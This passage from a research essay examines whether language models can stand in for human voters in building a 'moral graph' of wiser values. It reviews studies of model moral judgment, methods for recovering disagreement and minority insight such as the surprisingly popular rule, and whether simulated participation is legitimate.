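This works if the graph is only meant to record opinion. Klingefjord and colleagues want more from it, because they expect voters to check the reasons in a story against their own lives. A forecast predicts the result of that check without carrying it out. If the majority would accept a charming but foolish story, an accurate forecast will predict that they accept it, and no one is there to object. Amin and colleagues similarly warn that their results may not carry over to moral judgments, and that in some decisions the people affected need to take part however accurate the estimates are.

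### Does a model's own moral judgment count for anything?

A different defence is that models are good moral judges themselves, so their votes would be worth having even when they differ from the majority's. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column.

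Such ratings may reward good prose, because models write fluently and readers can mistake an orderly answer for a wise one. Voting on a moral graph requires no prose, so writing well might not help a model do it.

Kilov and colleagues tried to measure moral skill in more detail. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 and a group of laypeople read 12 published moral dilemmas. For each one, they picked out the features that mattered, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion, and named any missing information. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

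No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four of them. Assessors would choose GPT-4o's answer over the human one about 58% of the time when judging which better identified what mattered. The human answers were also better than a typical layperson's, because the researchers had selected the best of the four to six they had for each dilemma.

Some of this success may come from the dilemmas themselves, which had been published and which the models could have seen in training. The dilemmas also came with the morally important facts already picked out, in loaded words such as "steal" or "save" and with irrelevant details removed. *Beyond Verdicts*, by three of the same researchers (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar), surveyed 69 papers that tested models' moral competence and found only one that made models find the relevant facts in raw information. Three-quarters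 of the papers scored models against a reference answer, while only 15% considered whether an answer was reasonable even if it differed from the reference.

Kilov and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 12 new dilemmas that hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. This time three models did significantly worse than laypeople at noticing what mattered. Assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one only about 41% of the time. The models were still about as good as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at naming missing information. Newer models may well be better at noticing the important facts.

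The second experiment also weakens the objection that assessors simply preferred the way models write. If they had, the models should have won again on the new dilemmas. Kilov and colleagues still list differences in style as a limitation, and suggest having models rewrite the human answers so that both sound alike.

Models' weakness at noticing what matters in a situation may be less of a problem for wisdom votes than for other work. A story in a moral graph already names the old value, the new value and what the person learned, so a model that only votes has little left to notice. A model that conducts interviews or writes the stories has to decide what matters in a person's account, and anything it omits would affect every later vote. People who know the situation can sometimes spot what a story leaves out, such as a grieving friend's wish to be alone.

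Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and assessors rated their answers no higher than the laypeople's. Training in philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas, or it may help but lay assessors can't see it. In that case, high ratings for a model's advice are weak evidence that the advice is good, and an ethicist is a less demanding benchmark than the title suggests.

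### Consistency without correctness

A consistency test checks only whether a model's choices are transitive, meaning that they fit a single ranking, so it doesn't require deciding whose answers are right. *Do large language models rank moral values?* illustrates a failure with three military targets. Hitting the first would make civilians watch enemy soldiers die, hitting the second would destroy an ally's tanks, and hitting the third would destroy a religious site. A model could call the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. Even if it defended each choice eloquently, the three choices would not fit any single ranking of the harms.

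The models often failed this test, but passing would not have shown good judgment. A model that always treated disloyalty as worse than physical injury would be perfectly transitive, and most people would think it badly wrong. The researchers call transitivity necessary but not sufficient. The test can still rule out a rater, because a model whose comparisons are circular has no settled judgment for a moral graph to record.

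There is a complication when a model represents many people. Imagine that three friends rank the ways to treat someone who is grieving.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Keep company | Cheer up | Leave alone |
| Ben | Cheer up | Leave alone | Keep company |
| Cleo | Leave alone | Keep company | Cheer up |

Each of the three raters is consistent, but two prefer keeping someone company to cheering them up, two prefer cheering them up to leaving them alone, and two prefer leaving them alone to keeping them company. A model that copied this group's votes exactly would fail a test for a single ranking, even though it accurately reproduced how the group disagrees.

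To allow for this, the researchers also checked whether each set of choices could come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. Only 13 of the models' 60 sets could. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each produced 5 such sets out of 12, and Gemini and Llama produced none. Choices that accurately represented a divided population would have passed this check, so moral pluralism doesn't explain most of the inconsistency.

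### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of wisdom ratings would use new stories from real people's lives. At least a few dozen people should read each one, so that researchers learn the size of the majority as well as which side it takes. Some readers should judge the same stories again after two weeks, to show how much of the disagreement comes from individuals judging inconsistently. The researchers would then score the model's forecast of people's judgments separately from its own verdict, and report results for stories that divide people separately from results for easy ones.

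They would also need to know why a model agrees or disagrees. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 models choose the better of two answers and compare them on qualities such as clarity and detail. Models that picked different winners still agreed about 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality, but they weighted the qualities differently. When Cao and colleagues kept the models' comparisons and refitted only the weights, average agreement with reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Fitting the weights to the priorities of the people who supplied the labels can therefore raise a model's agreement score without changing how it compares the answers on each quality.

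For wisdom comparisons, researchers could break the definition into parts in the same way. They could ask people and models whether the new value keeps what was good in the old one, whether it adds something the person had missed, and whether the person could now do without the old value. If a model agreed with people on all three parts but still voted differently, they would be disagreeing about how much each part matters. If it disagreed on the parts, it would probably have misread the story.

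The test would need enough voters with experience of the situation, because running AltRA-Test within that group takes at least three of its votes on each of about 100 stories. In the American trial, 60 participants had had or considered an abortion. They made three judgments each, for a total of 180 votes, which would cover only 60 stories even if the software had shown them nothing but abortion stories. Cases where experienced voters disagree with everyone else would be the most informative, because a model can score well on the others by following the majority.

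All of these measures still compare one set of opinions with another. Klingefjord and colleagues' definition allows a firmer test, because it implies that someone who has become wiser should no longer need the old value in that context. Researchers could return months later to people who had adopted the new value and ask whether they still relied on it or had gone back to the old one. If many had gone back, that would count against the arrow, however many voters or models had approved it. Such a study would be slow and would need real people, but it could show that a majority was wrong.

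## Recovering disagreement and minority insight

Model raters understate disagreement among people, and they can also miss a minority who are right. These problems need different remedies. Suppose 40 of 100 people think it wiser to keep a grieving friend company and 60 think it wiser to cheer the friend up. A model that reports this split has recovered all the disagreement, but a majority vote on its figures still favors cheering the friend up. If the 40 know something the others don't, researchers need another way to discover it.

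*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a study of 15 models forecasting 254 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets. Combining forecasts helps when the forecasters' errors are only weakly correlated, and a wide spread of estimates doesn't guarantee that. A hundred personas could disagree as much as people do and still all lack the knowledge people gain from being widowed.

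### Asking for the spread

Researchers often measure the spread of a model's answers by asking it the same question many times and treating the answers as a population. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, compared this with asking the model to describe the population. They used two sets of human answers. In one, 727 Americans rated short moral scenarios (144 in total) from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The other consisted of answers to 38 questions about moral beliefs from an international survey on family life, which covered 32 countries with at least 1,000 people in each.

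In one version, the model estimated the percentage of people who would choose each answer. In another, it estimated only the average and standard deviation, and the researchers drew answers from a bell curve with those values, cut off at the ends of the scale. They also averaged the two results. The table shows what share of the model's answers would have to change to match people's. The family figures cover the 36 questions with fixed answer options, for all countries combined.

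| Method | GPT-5, moral scenarios | GPT-4.1, family survey | Llama 3.3 70B, family survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question 500 times | 54% | 52% | 55% |
| Personas of real participants | not tested | not tested | 37% |
| Average and standard deviation | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Stated percentages | 27% | 13% | 24% |
| Mean of the last two methods | 27% | 17% | 25% |

The comparison on the moral scenarios is a little unfair. The repeated prompt asked for the model's own rating, while the other prompts asked it to predict people's responses, so some of the improvement comes from changing the question. But in the family survey, the repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, and repetition did just as badly.

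The best method depends on the model. Qwen3 32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and it did better when asked for an average and a standard deviation. Asking for those would not help with wisdom comparisons, because "yes", "no" and "not sure" have no average, so a model rater would have to state percentages.

The models were less accurate at predicting which questions divide people most. GPT-5's predicted standard deviations correlated at 0.53 with the real ones, and its confidence in a rating did not predict how far that rating was from the human average. It was much better at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing, with a correlation of 0.81. A model could therefore check the stories in a moral graph for confusing wording before anyone votes on them.

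Stated percentages can also be too even. Liu and colleagues found that the entropy of models' stated percentages on the World Values Survey was between 0.83 and 0.87, compared with 0.766 for people. Unlike unanimous personas, which hide real disputes, forecasts that lean towards an even split make settled questions look disputed. If the forecast is 55–45 on a story that people would accept 75–25, a majority rule would still include the arrow, but a stricter rule might drop it.

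### When the percentages and the vote disagree

A model's stated percentages and its own vote often favour different answers, as they did on 37% of the survey questions that Liu and colleagues tested. They propose a compromise that mixes the two:

blend = *w* × (probability the model gives each answer when it votes) + (1 − *w*) × (percentage it states)

Suppose a model estimates that 45% of people would accept a story, but gives "yes" a probability of 95% when it votes. If the vote has a weight *w* of 0.2, the blend gives "yes" 0.19 + 0.36, or 55%. The most likely answer now agrees with the model's vote, and most of the spread remains. Across six models and three surveys, the blend agreed with the model's top answer 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the stated percentages. It matched people slightly less well, as the share of answers that would have to change to match theirs rose from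 28.8% to 33.8%.

This is useful for judging simulators, since a model shouldn't get credit for percentages that its own answers contradict. It is less useful for a moral graph, because the model's vote was no better than its stated percentages at finding the answer most people chose. Moving towards the vote therefore makes the estimated spread of answers somewhat less accurate without identifying the majority answer any better. Someone building a graph could instead send stories to human voters when the two methods pick different sides.

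### Learning from a small human sample

Training a model on people's own answers is another way to recover disagreement, and it can help the model predict individual choices. Gudiño-Rosero trained six models on the choices of participants in Brazil. On proposals from Lula's programme that left-wing participants chose, all six were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule that people always back their own side.

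*LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing* (Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites less encouraging evidence on training, in which tuned models and digital twins often failed to beat a well-configured ordinary model. Training also requires access to the model's weights, which most companies don't give.

The alternative is to leave the model alone and correct its answers afterwards. One such method is prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023. Researchers collect a model's answer for a large number of people and real answers from a small random sample of them. The sample shows how far the model is off on average, and they subtract that error from the large set:

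estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*(*x*ⱼ))

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for a person, *y* is the person's real answer, *N* is the number of people with only a model answer, and *n* is the number with both answers.

Suppose 1,000 personas judge the story about the grieving friend, and 72% say yes. Researchers also ask 100 real people, and 60 say yes, compared with 70 of the 100 personas matched to those people. The personas' rate is 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 72 − 10, or 62%.

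The personas help only if they make the estimate more precise than the 100 people would alone. The variance of the estimate is

var(*f*) / *N* + var(*y* − *f*) / *n*

so what matters is how well each persona matches its own person. The table uses a story that 60% of people accept.

| Personas | Match their own person | What 100 people plus 1,000 personas are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% say yes | 80% of the time | about 114 people |
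| 95% say yes, regardless of the person | 59% of the time | about 82 people |

In the second row, the near-unanimous personas make the estimate worse than ignoring them would, because they add noise and no information. A refinement of the method scales down the model's answers when they carry little information about individuals. This would raise the 114 to about 144 and keep the near-unanimous personas from doing much harm, but it can't make them useful. The correction removes a model's average error without adding information about who disagrees.

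Few arrows would get 100 human votes. Researchers could instead have people judge a random sample of stories and work out how much more often the model accepts a story than people do. That would give a fair estimate of how many of the 3,570 possible pairs people would accept, but it would not show which ones.

Jiang and Liu note that methods like this usually take one answer from the model for each person, although further answers cost almost nothing. They asked the model several times and trained a small program to predict the person's real answer from all of the model's answers. In an artificial test where the true value depended on more than the model's average, the error was 0.33 with one answer, 0.15 with the average of eight, and 0.08 with all eight. On real data, the method cut the error in predicting individuals by 24% and 27% on two surveys and by up to 71% on a school test, compared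 with the uncorrected model. The method relies on variation between a model's repeated answers, so it would have had little to use on questions like benefits fraud, where GPT-5.4's Singaporean personas gave the same answer every time.

### Giving the model people's values

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used personas that describe what people care about, whereas personas usually describe who people are. For each topic, such as family or money, the researchers estimated how often Reddit commenters mention each of 60 values. For each dilemma, they then drew as many value profiles as there were human verdicts. Each profile was a short list of weighted values, and the model judged the dilemma once with each profile in its prompt.

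The average gap between the models' and commenters' shares of "acceptable" verdicts was 22 percentage points for the pool of all ten models and fell to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. The ten values the models mentioned most made up 51.3% of all mentions, down from 81.6%, and values that had hardly appeared before became more common. Profiles based on the six broad categories of moral foundations theory gave no improvement, so the detail of the 60 values seems to matter.

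The results on the most divisive dilemmas look too good. The gap there fell from 31 points to 5, but two groups of 32 real commenters would differ by about 10 points through chance alone. One reason for caution is that the researchers built the profiles from the same comments they then scored the method against. On 300 dilemmas that they had not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11. That 54.2% improvement is still large, but the new dilemmas came from the same forum, so the test doesn't show whether the profiles would work for people elsewhere.

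A moral graph already contains something like these profiles. Each participant in the American trial had a values card, and researchers could have a model judge other stories with one card at a time in its prompt. Nobody has reported doing this. It would probably recover more disagreement than prompting with ages and religions, but only for values that somebody has already written down. It would also use each value in proportion to how common it is, so a value that 5 people in 100 hold would guide about 5 votes in 100. That is right for an opinion poll, but it gives the widowed people no way to outvote the majority.

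### More popular than people predicted

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule for cases where the majority is wrong. Researchers ask everyone which answer is right and how many other people will choose each answer. They pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they expect to be in the minority. The people who say yes expect almost everybody to agree. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, so the rule picks "no".

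The same calculation works for the two ways of treating a grieving friend.

| Voters | Share of all voters | Average prediction of the share choosing M |
|---|---|---|
| Chose M (keep company) | 40% | 32.5% |
| Chose P (cheer up) | 60% | 20% |
| Everyone | 100% | 25% |

People predicted that M would get 25% of the votes and P would get 75%, but M gets 40% and P gets 60%. A majority vote would pick P, but the surprisingly popular answer is M because it gets 15 points more than people predicted.

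To see why this should find the right answer, imagine two possible worlds. In one, keeping a grieving friend company really does help more, and 40% of people choose M. In the other it doesn't, and 10% choose M anyway. Everybody knows these two figures, but nobody is sure which world they live in. They treat their own opinion as a clue, so M's supporters predict a higher share than P's supporters do, but all the predictions fall between 10% and 40%. If M is right, the real share is 40%, which is above the average prediction. If M is wrong, it is 10%, which is below it. The majority favours P in both worlds, so a majority vote can't tell them apart. (The table's predictions are what perfect reasoners would say if they began by giving M a 43% chance of being right.)

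Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem. People on both sides of the Philadelphia question were about equally confident, and Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with ideal voters.

They tested their rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, whether a skin lesion was malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, so their predictions seldom changed the result.

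The art prices are the best parallel to moral advice. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Everybody knows that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge again for every voter. Most people have likewise heard that friends should cheer each other up. If 60 people vote based on that advice, the result reflects much less than 60 people's independent experience.

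The rule could work with as few votes as an arrow had in the American trial. With 15 voters who predict as in the table, it would pick M about 91% of the time if M is right, compared with 21% for a majority vote. If M is wrong, it would still pick M about 6% of the time. These figures assume people's predictions are as orderly as in the example, which real ones won't be.

Voters could also cheat. Someone who wants "Religious Adherence" to win could predict that almost nobody will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment scheme that rewards accurate predictions and makes honest answers the best strategy. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) describes a related scheme that pays people for predicting the result before they vote, but counts all votes equally and follows the majority. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the rule to rankings of longer lists in *Surprisingly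 Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*. Asking voters for complete predictions would take too long, but they found that even partial predictions were enough to beat ordinary voting methods.

Like a moral graph, the rule is meant to let expertise shape the result without anyone choosing the experts. According to PsyPost, Seung called it elitist because it tries to identify people with expert knowledge, but still democratic because nobody has to name them beforehand.

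### Whether there is a fact to find

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule picks the best answer given the evidence voters have. The proof assumes that one answer is right and that the votes would have been different if a different answer had been right. For example, Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, and more people would say "Philadelphia" if Philadelphia were the capital. It is much less clear that these assumptions hold for "M is wiser than P".

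Some people would apply the rule to questions whose answers nobody can check. Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for artistic merit and legal or historical disputes. The Overcoming Bias post *Majoritarian Philosophy* lists the surprisingly popular answers among leading philosophers as one of four possible signs of philosophical truth.

Ordinary people seem less sure that there is a truth to find. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, report that most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Yet *Moral Bayesianism* reports that people's moral judgments are more like beliefs than desires in how their strength follows a basic law of probability. People may therefore reason about right and wrong as if there were moral facts, whatever they say when asked directly, though neither result shows whether such facts exist.

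When a question has no factual answer, the rule still chooses a response, and that response can be a bad one. Suppose 8 people in 100 think that the bereaved should simply get over it, and the others predict that only 3 do, because hardly anyone says this aloud. The rule would choose this view because it is surprisingly popular. Its surprising popularity shows only that the view is more common than people realise, which can happen when people are embarrassed by an opinion or when those who hold it rarely mix with those who don't.

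The moral graph trial's definition of wisdom is partly about what happens to people, which makes the surprisingly popular rule easier to apply. On that definition, M is wiser than P if someone who has learned to keep a friend company no longer needs to try to cheer the friend up. Widowed people may have evidence about this from their own experience, and the rule is good at finding evidence that only some voters hold. It suits the question about grief better than the question about the Christian girl, where many of the people who disagree already know the same facts and differ about what matters. Researchers could check whether a surprisingly popular value reflects insight by seeing who supports it. The case for insight is stronger if the support comes mostly from people who have been through the situation than if it comes evenly from everyone.

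### People vote and models predict

This rule would add a question to every story, because participants would have to predict the vote as well as cast one. A model could supply the predictions instead. There appears to be no published test of this, so the arguments for and against it rely on related results.

The first difficulty is that the rule would fail if the model forecast the votes very accurately. If it correctly predicted that 40% of people would choose M, M would be as popular as predicted and the rule would give no reason to favor it. The predictions have to come from somebody who knows how such votes usually go but doesn't know which answer is right. Human voters are in that position because they predict from their own limited knowledge, but a model may or may not be.

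Errors in the model's forecast could also determine the result. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compares models' estimates of Kamala Harris's favourability in the 2024 campaign with polls. The median model's estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points too high. An error of that size in M's favour would cancel most or all of the 15-point surprise in the example. Models can do better on well-documented questions. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports that simulated votes in the 2021 Czech election were about as accurate as the last polls before it. But the researchers gave those models data about real voters, and nobody has polled people about most pairs of values.

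A model's pull towards the common answer would cause mistakes in the other direction. If M is the worse choice and 10% of people choose it, a model that exaggerates the majority might predict 4%, which would make M look surprisingly popular. The same would happen to nearly every unusual value, wise or foolish, and the graph would fill with them. Researchers could reduce this by asking people for predictions on a sample of the stories and correcting the model's forecasts by the average difference between the two.

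A safer use of the forecasts is to choose what people should look at next. If many more people accept a story than the model predicted, the story is worth showing to more voters and to people with experience of the situation. A mistake then uses up some extra votes but doesn't put a wrong arrow in the graph.

The surprisingly popular rule loses most of its benefit when models do the voting as well. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of models answering the same questions and inferred each model's "prediction" of the others from how often their answers had agreed before. In this analysis, the rule did no better than a majority vote. The paper's explanation is that the rule corrects biases shared by a whole crowd, and that such biases are much weaker among capable models. The claim about weaker biases is doubtful for moral questions, where models share a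 preference for autonomy and inaction. The analysis also assumes that the models' errors are independent once the right answer is known, but tests of model panels contradict this. The simplest explanation is that the rule needs a few voters who know something the rest don't, and a set of similar models may not contain any.

### Designs that protect a minority

Other designs protect a minority by changing what the group produces. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024, helps small groups write a statement that they can all support. Each person writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. The system then uses these predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. The participants critique the winning statement and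 get a revised version.

Predicting each person's ranking separately avoids one problem with ordinary preference training, which pools everyone's preferences into a single score. Four voters can still outvote one dissenter in the election, so the critiques probably do more for minorities, because they let the dissenter say what is wrong in their own words before the next draft. A similar step might have helped the participant who accepted "Religious Adherence" only for Christians. If the chatbot had been required to revise the card after each objection, voters might have seen that condition.

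Generative social choice combines language models with the mathematics of voting to produce a list of statements and assign each person to one of them. With 100 people and 5 statements, each statement represents 20 people. The method guarantees that no 20 people would all strongly support a statement missing from the list while none of them strongly supports the one they were assigned. The same holds for any other level of support. A language model writes statements that suit a group and predicts how much each person would agree with them, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

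The guarantee covers the 5 widowed people out of 100 only if the list has at least 20 statements. It also covers any other group of that size that agrees, including one that thinks the bereaved should get over it. The method is therefore a good way to decide which values people get to compare, but it doesn't show which values are wiser.

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool to represent people who have relevant experience but are absent from a discussion, and tested it in a three-day student assembly on making a campus more sustainable. The 19 delegates had volunteered and already cared about the subject. The tool transcribed each group's discussion, proposed three kinds of people the decisions would affect, and wrote a short biography for each. It often proposed owners of small local businesses and the staff who would have to carry out the plans. After a group chose one,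 the tool listed points of disagreement and missing perspectives, and it could suggest a question for a panel of experts.

Delegates agreed strongly that the tool had started discussion of missing perspectives, rating it 6.16 on average, apparently out of 7. They gave the suggested questions 5.42, and some called them too general. Some groups went on to recommend questions about what sustainability policies would cost small businesses. Delegates also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them than before the assembly. The tool may not have caused this change, because delegates had also spent the day in other discussions and there was no comparison group.

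One delegate warned that the tool might stifle diversity by "acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and preferred that it simply list missing points without presenting them as a person's views. This is a sensible precaution, because personas often repeat what outsiders suppose a group thinks. Outsiders can easily guess that a business owner worries about costs, but what widowed people know about grief is valuable because others would not guess it.

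| Design | What the model does | What people do | What 5 widowed people in 100 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on a story | Writes the story | Vote | Their value wins if most voters accept the story |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Could forecast the votes | Vote and predict others' votes | Their value can win with fewer than half the votes |
| Habermas Machine | Drafts statements and predicts rankings | Write opinions and critiques | Their objections can change the next draft |
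| Generative social choice | Writes statements and predicts agreement | Give their opinions | A guaranteed place if the list has 20 statements or more |
| Empty chair | Speaks for absent people | Discuss what it raises | A rough version of their view if they are absent |

Only the first two designs choose between values, and only the surprisingly popular rule can pick a value that most voters voted against. A moral graph could combine several of these designs. Generative social choice could select the cards, a round of critiques could improve the stories, and people could vote and predict how others will vote.

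### Having a say

Even if a simulation predicted every vote correctly, the people it stood for would not have taken part, and many critics think this is enough to rule it out. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on giving AI systems human values and found that most never defined values and used preferences instead. They warn that as researchers replace human raters with synthetic data and model judges, they may close off other ways for people to contest the values in these systems.

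Besides supplying data, a person who votes can reject the question, attach a condition, come away with a different view, or complain afterwards if the result is wrong. A simulated participant does none of this on anyone's behalf. Most participants in the American trial thought their value's position in the graph was fair, perhaps partly because they had helped to put it there.

Simulating participants takes away everyone's chance to be selected and say something the researchers did not expect. Defenders of simulation can answer that the trial also excluded most people, since it used 500 Americans to represent the whole country, and that nobody calls an opinion poll illegitimate for doing the same. But anyone could have been one of those 500.

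The alternative to a simulated vote is often no vote, because people will never judge every pair of values. If nobody votes on a pair, the company that trains the model settles the question by default, probably without noticing. A reasonable forecast of what people would say seems better, provided the graph marks which arrows are based on forecasts and people can overturn them.

Some researchers propose giving each person a digital twin that votes for them and that they can correct. This keeps a link between the person and the vote, and it could suit people who have no time to take part. But most people would probably never check how their twin voted. A twin that wrongly voted with the majority would also be hard to catch, because its votes would look normal.

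How much weight the objection carries depends on what the votes are for. If they are evidence about which value is wiser, an accurate model's votes are as good as people's. But even an accurate model can't replace people if voting is a way for them to consent to the values of a system that millions use. Klingefjord and colleagues want a moral graph to serve both purposes. They argue that it finds wise values, and they also asked participants whether they felt represented and whether the outcome was fair. A model could take over some of the work of finding wise values, but people would still have to give their own consent.

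Even on the first view, researchers need to keep asking people. They can tell that a simulation is accurate only by comparing it with real votes, and people's views change, partly in response to the systems that researchers build from them. The model's answers would still look reasonable after they stopped matching anyone's views.
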